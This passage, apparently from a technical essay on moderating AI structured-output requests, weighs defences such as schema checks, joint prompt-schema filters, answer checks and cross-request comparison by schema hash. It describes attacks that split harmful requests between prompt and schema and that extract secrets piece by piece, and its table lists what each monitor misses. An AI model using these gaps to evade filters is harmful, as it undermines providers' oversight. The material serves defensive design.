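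A filter that checks each field as the model fills it in could stop generation early. The filter also needs to read the full form before the service releases it, because a schema can divide a recipe into 20 fields with one step in each.

The receiving program should get the same parsed object that the filter approved, because parsing the raw text a second time can give a different result. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found this with tool calls. A provider can't control how a customer's software parses an answer, but it can rewrite the approved object in a standard form and send that. The log should still keep the raw answer, because rewriting could remove an odd spelling that a reviewer would want to see.

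### Comparing requests from one account

An automated system can count messages and schemas by their hashes, so it could find the probing pattern described earlier without reading any text. For example, it could detect if developer 417 sent "Fill in the form." 60 times in one day with 58 different schemas and got 41 refusals.

An honest developer designing a form might also send the same test message with dozens of slightly different schemas. Refusals are a better clue, because drafts of a contact form should rarely cause any. But safety testers will cause many, and OpenAI warns that people may disguise threats as routine research.

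This stage can also detect when someone is extracting a secret in small pieces. A form with a single yes-or-no field for whether Midnight Soup contains leeks might pass every other check. A hundred such forms from one account, each with a different ingredient, would reveal most of the ingredient list.

Schema hashes could also help connect accounts. If the same unusual schema appears on five new accounts within an hour, one person may control all five. Different users may also have copied it from the same tutorial, so the provider should check the schema's contents before acting.

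### Honest users with alarming schemas

Moderation companies and safety testers will repeatedly trigger these checks, because both have good reasons to put harmful phrases in their schemas.

Harmful requests are rare, which makes false positives a serious problem. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

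$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094.$$

Out of 10 million requests a day, the filter flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 99,990 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct. Blocking every flagged request would turn away about 100,000 legitimate ones.

Flagged requests can go to a second filter, but it needs different evidence from the first so that the two don't make the same mistakes. Suppose the second filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's, 855 harmful and about 1,000 honest requests remain flagged, so 46% of the final flags are correct. But if half of the first filter's false alarms come from moderation apps, and the second filter flags all of those again because of the same alarming words, more than 50,000 honest requests remain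 flagged and only 1.7% of the flags are correct. If the first filter reads the schema, the second should read the completed answer, which for a moderation app might be only "category: threat".

Checking each schema once makes false positives easier to correct. A 1% false positive rate on 20,000 schemas wrongly flags 200, few enough for people to review. One mistake can affect a lot of traffic, since a large moderation company might send 500,000 requests a day with the same schema, but correcting it once fixes the problem for all those requests.

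A provider could let such customers register a schema and explain its purpose. The approval should cover only that schema from that account, so that someone who copied a tester's schema would not also get the tester's approval. If the schema has free-text fields, the provider should still check the answers. Registration would not stop a customer who lied about the purpose, and small developers might find it a nuisance.

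### Privacy and storage

Disk space is the smaller problem. If the messages and answer average 4 kilobytes per request, a day's log takes 40 gigabytes, and the stored schemas and hashes add about 1%.

The larger drawback is that a complete log contains material some customers don't want anyone to keep. Schemas can be sensitive too, as the clinic's list of patients shows. A provider that copied them into its logs would have to protect them as carefully as messages, with the same limits on who can read them and for how long.

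OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store content separately and log only references to it when volume or sensitive data is a concern. An operator can then give an engineer access to the log but not the content. A schema hash works well as a reference, because the engineer can still count how often a schema appears and how often the model refuses.

However, a hash doesn't fully hide the text. Someone who suspects that a form contains a particular patient's name can calculate the hash of that form and compare it with the log. The provider can prevent this by using a hash that depends on a secret key and keeping the key from the people who read the log.

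Under zero data retention, a provider could run the live checks and store only the verdict and the hash. With a system like Private Safety Processing, the customer could instead hold the full record, including the schemas.

### What each stage catches, misses and costs

The joint filter has its own row in the table because it has to run on individual requests. The costs are based on the figures from the examples.

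| Stage | Catches | Misses | Costs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | The sender's part in what looks like a model fault | Stops nothing by itself | About 1% more storage for schemas, and sensitive data to protect | Some tools record schemas; the full record is an inference |
| Schema check | Openly harmful schemas | Requests divided between prompt and schema | 20,000 checks a day, more if apps generate schemas | Zhang and colleagues tested the check; reusing verdicts is an inference |
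| Joint filter | Some divided requests | Most divided requests, in tests with guards from 2024 | 3 million to 10 million checks a day | Zhang and colleagues tested it; using schema verdicts to reduce the work is an inference |
| Marks on forced text | Wording that the sender supplied | The sender's purpose, and harm in free text | About 1% of generation time in one engine | Zhang and colleagues proposed it; Zhang and Arora built similar labels for speed |
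| Answer check | Harmful content that is plain in the completed form | Coded answers, and the difference between a test and a theft | One check per answer and a short delay | Researchers have tested output filters on ordinary text; adding field names and marks is an inference |
| Comparison across requests | Repeated probing, and secrets that leave in pieces | A first attempt that succeeds, and accounts that nothing connects | Stored records and a loss of privacy | OpenAI previewed a related system; using schema hashes is an inference |
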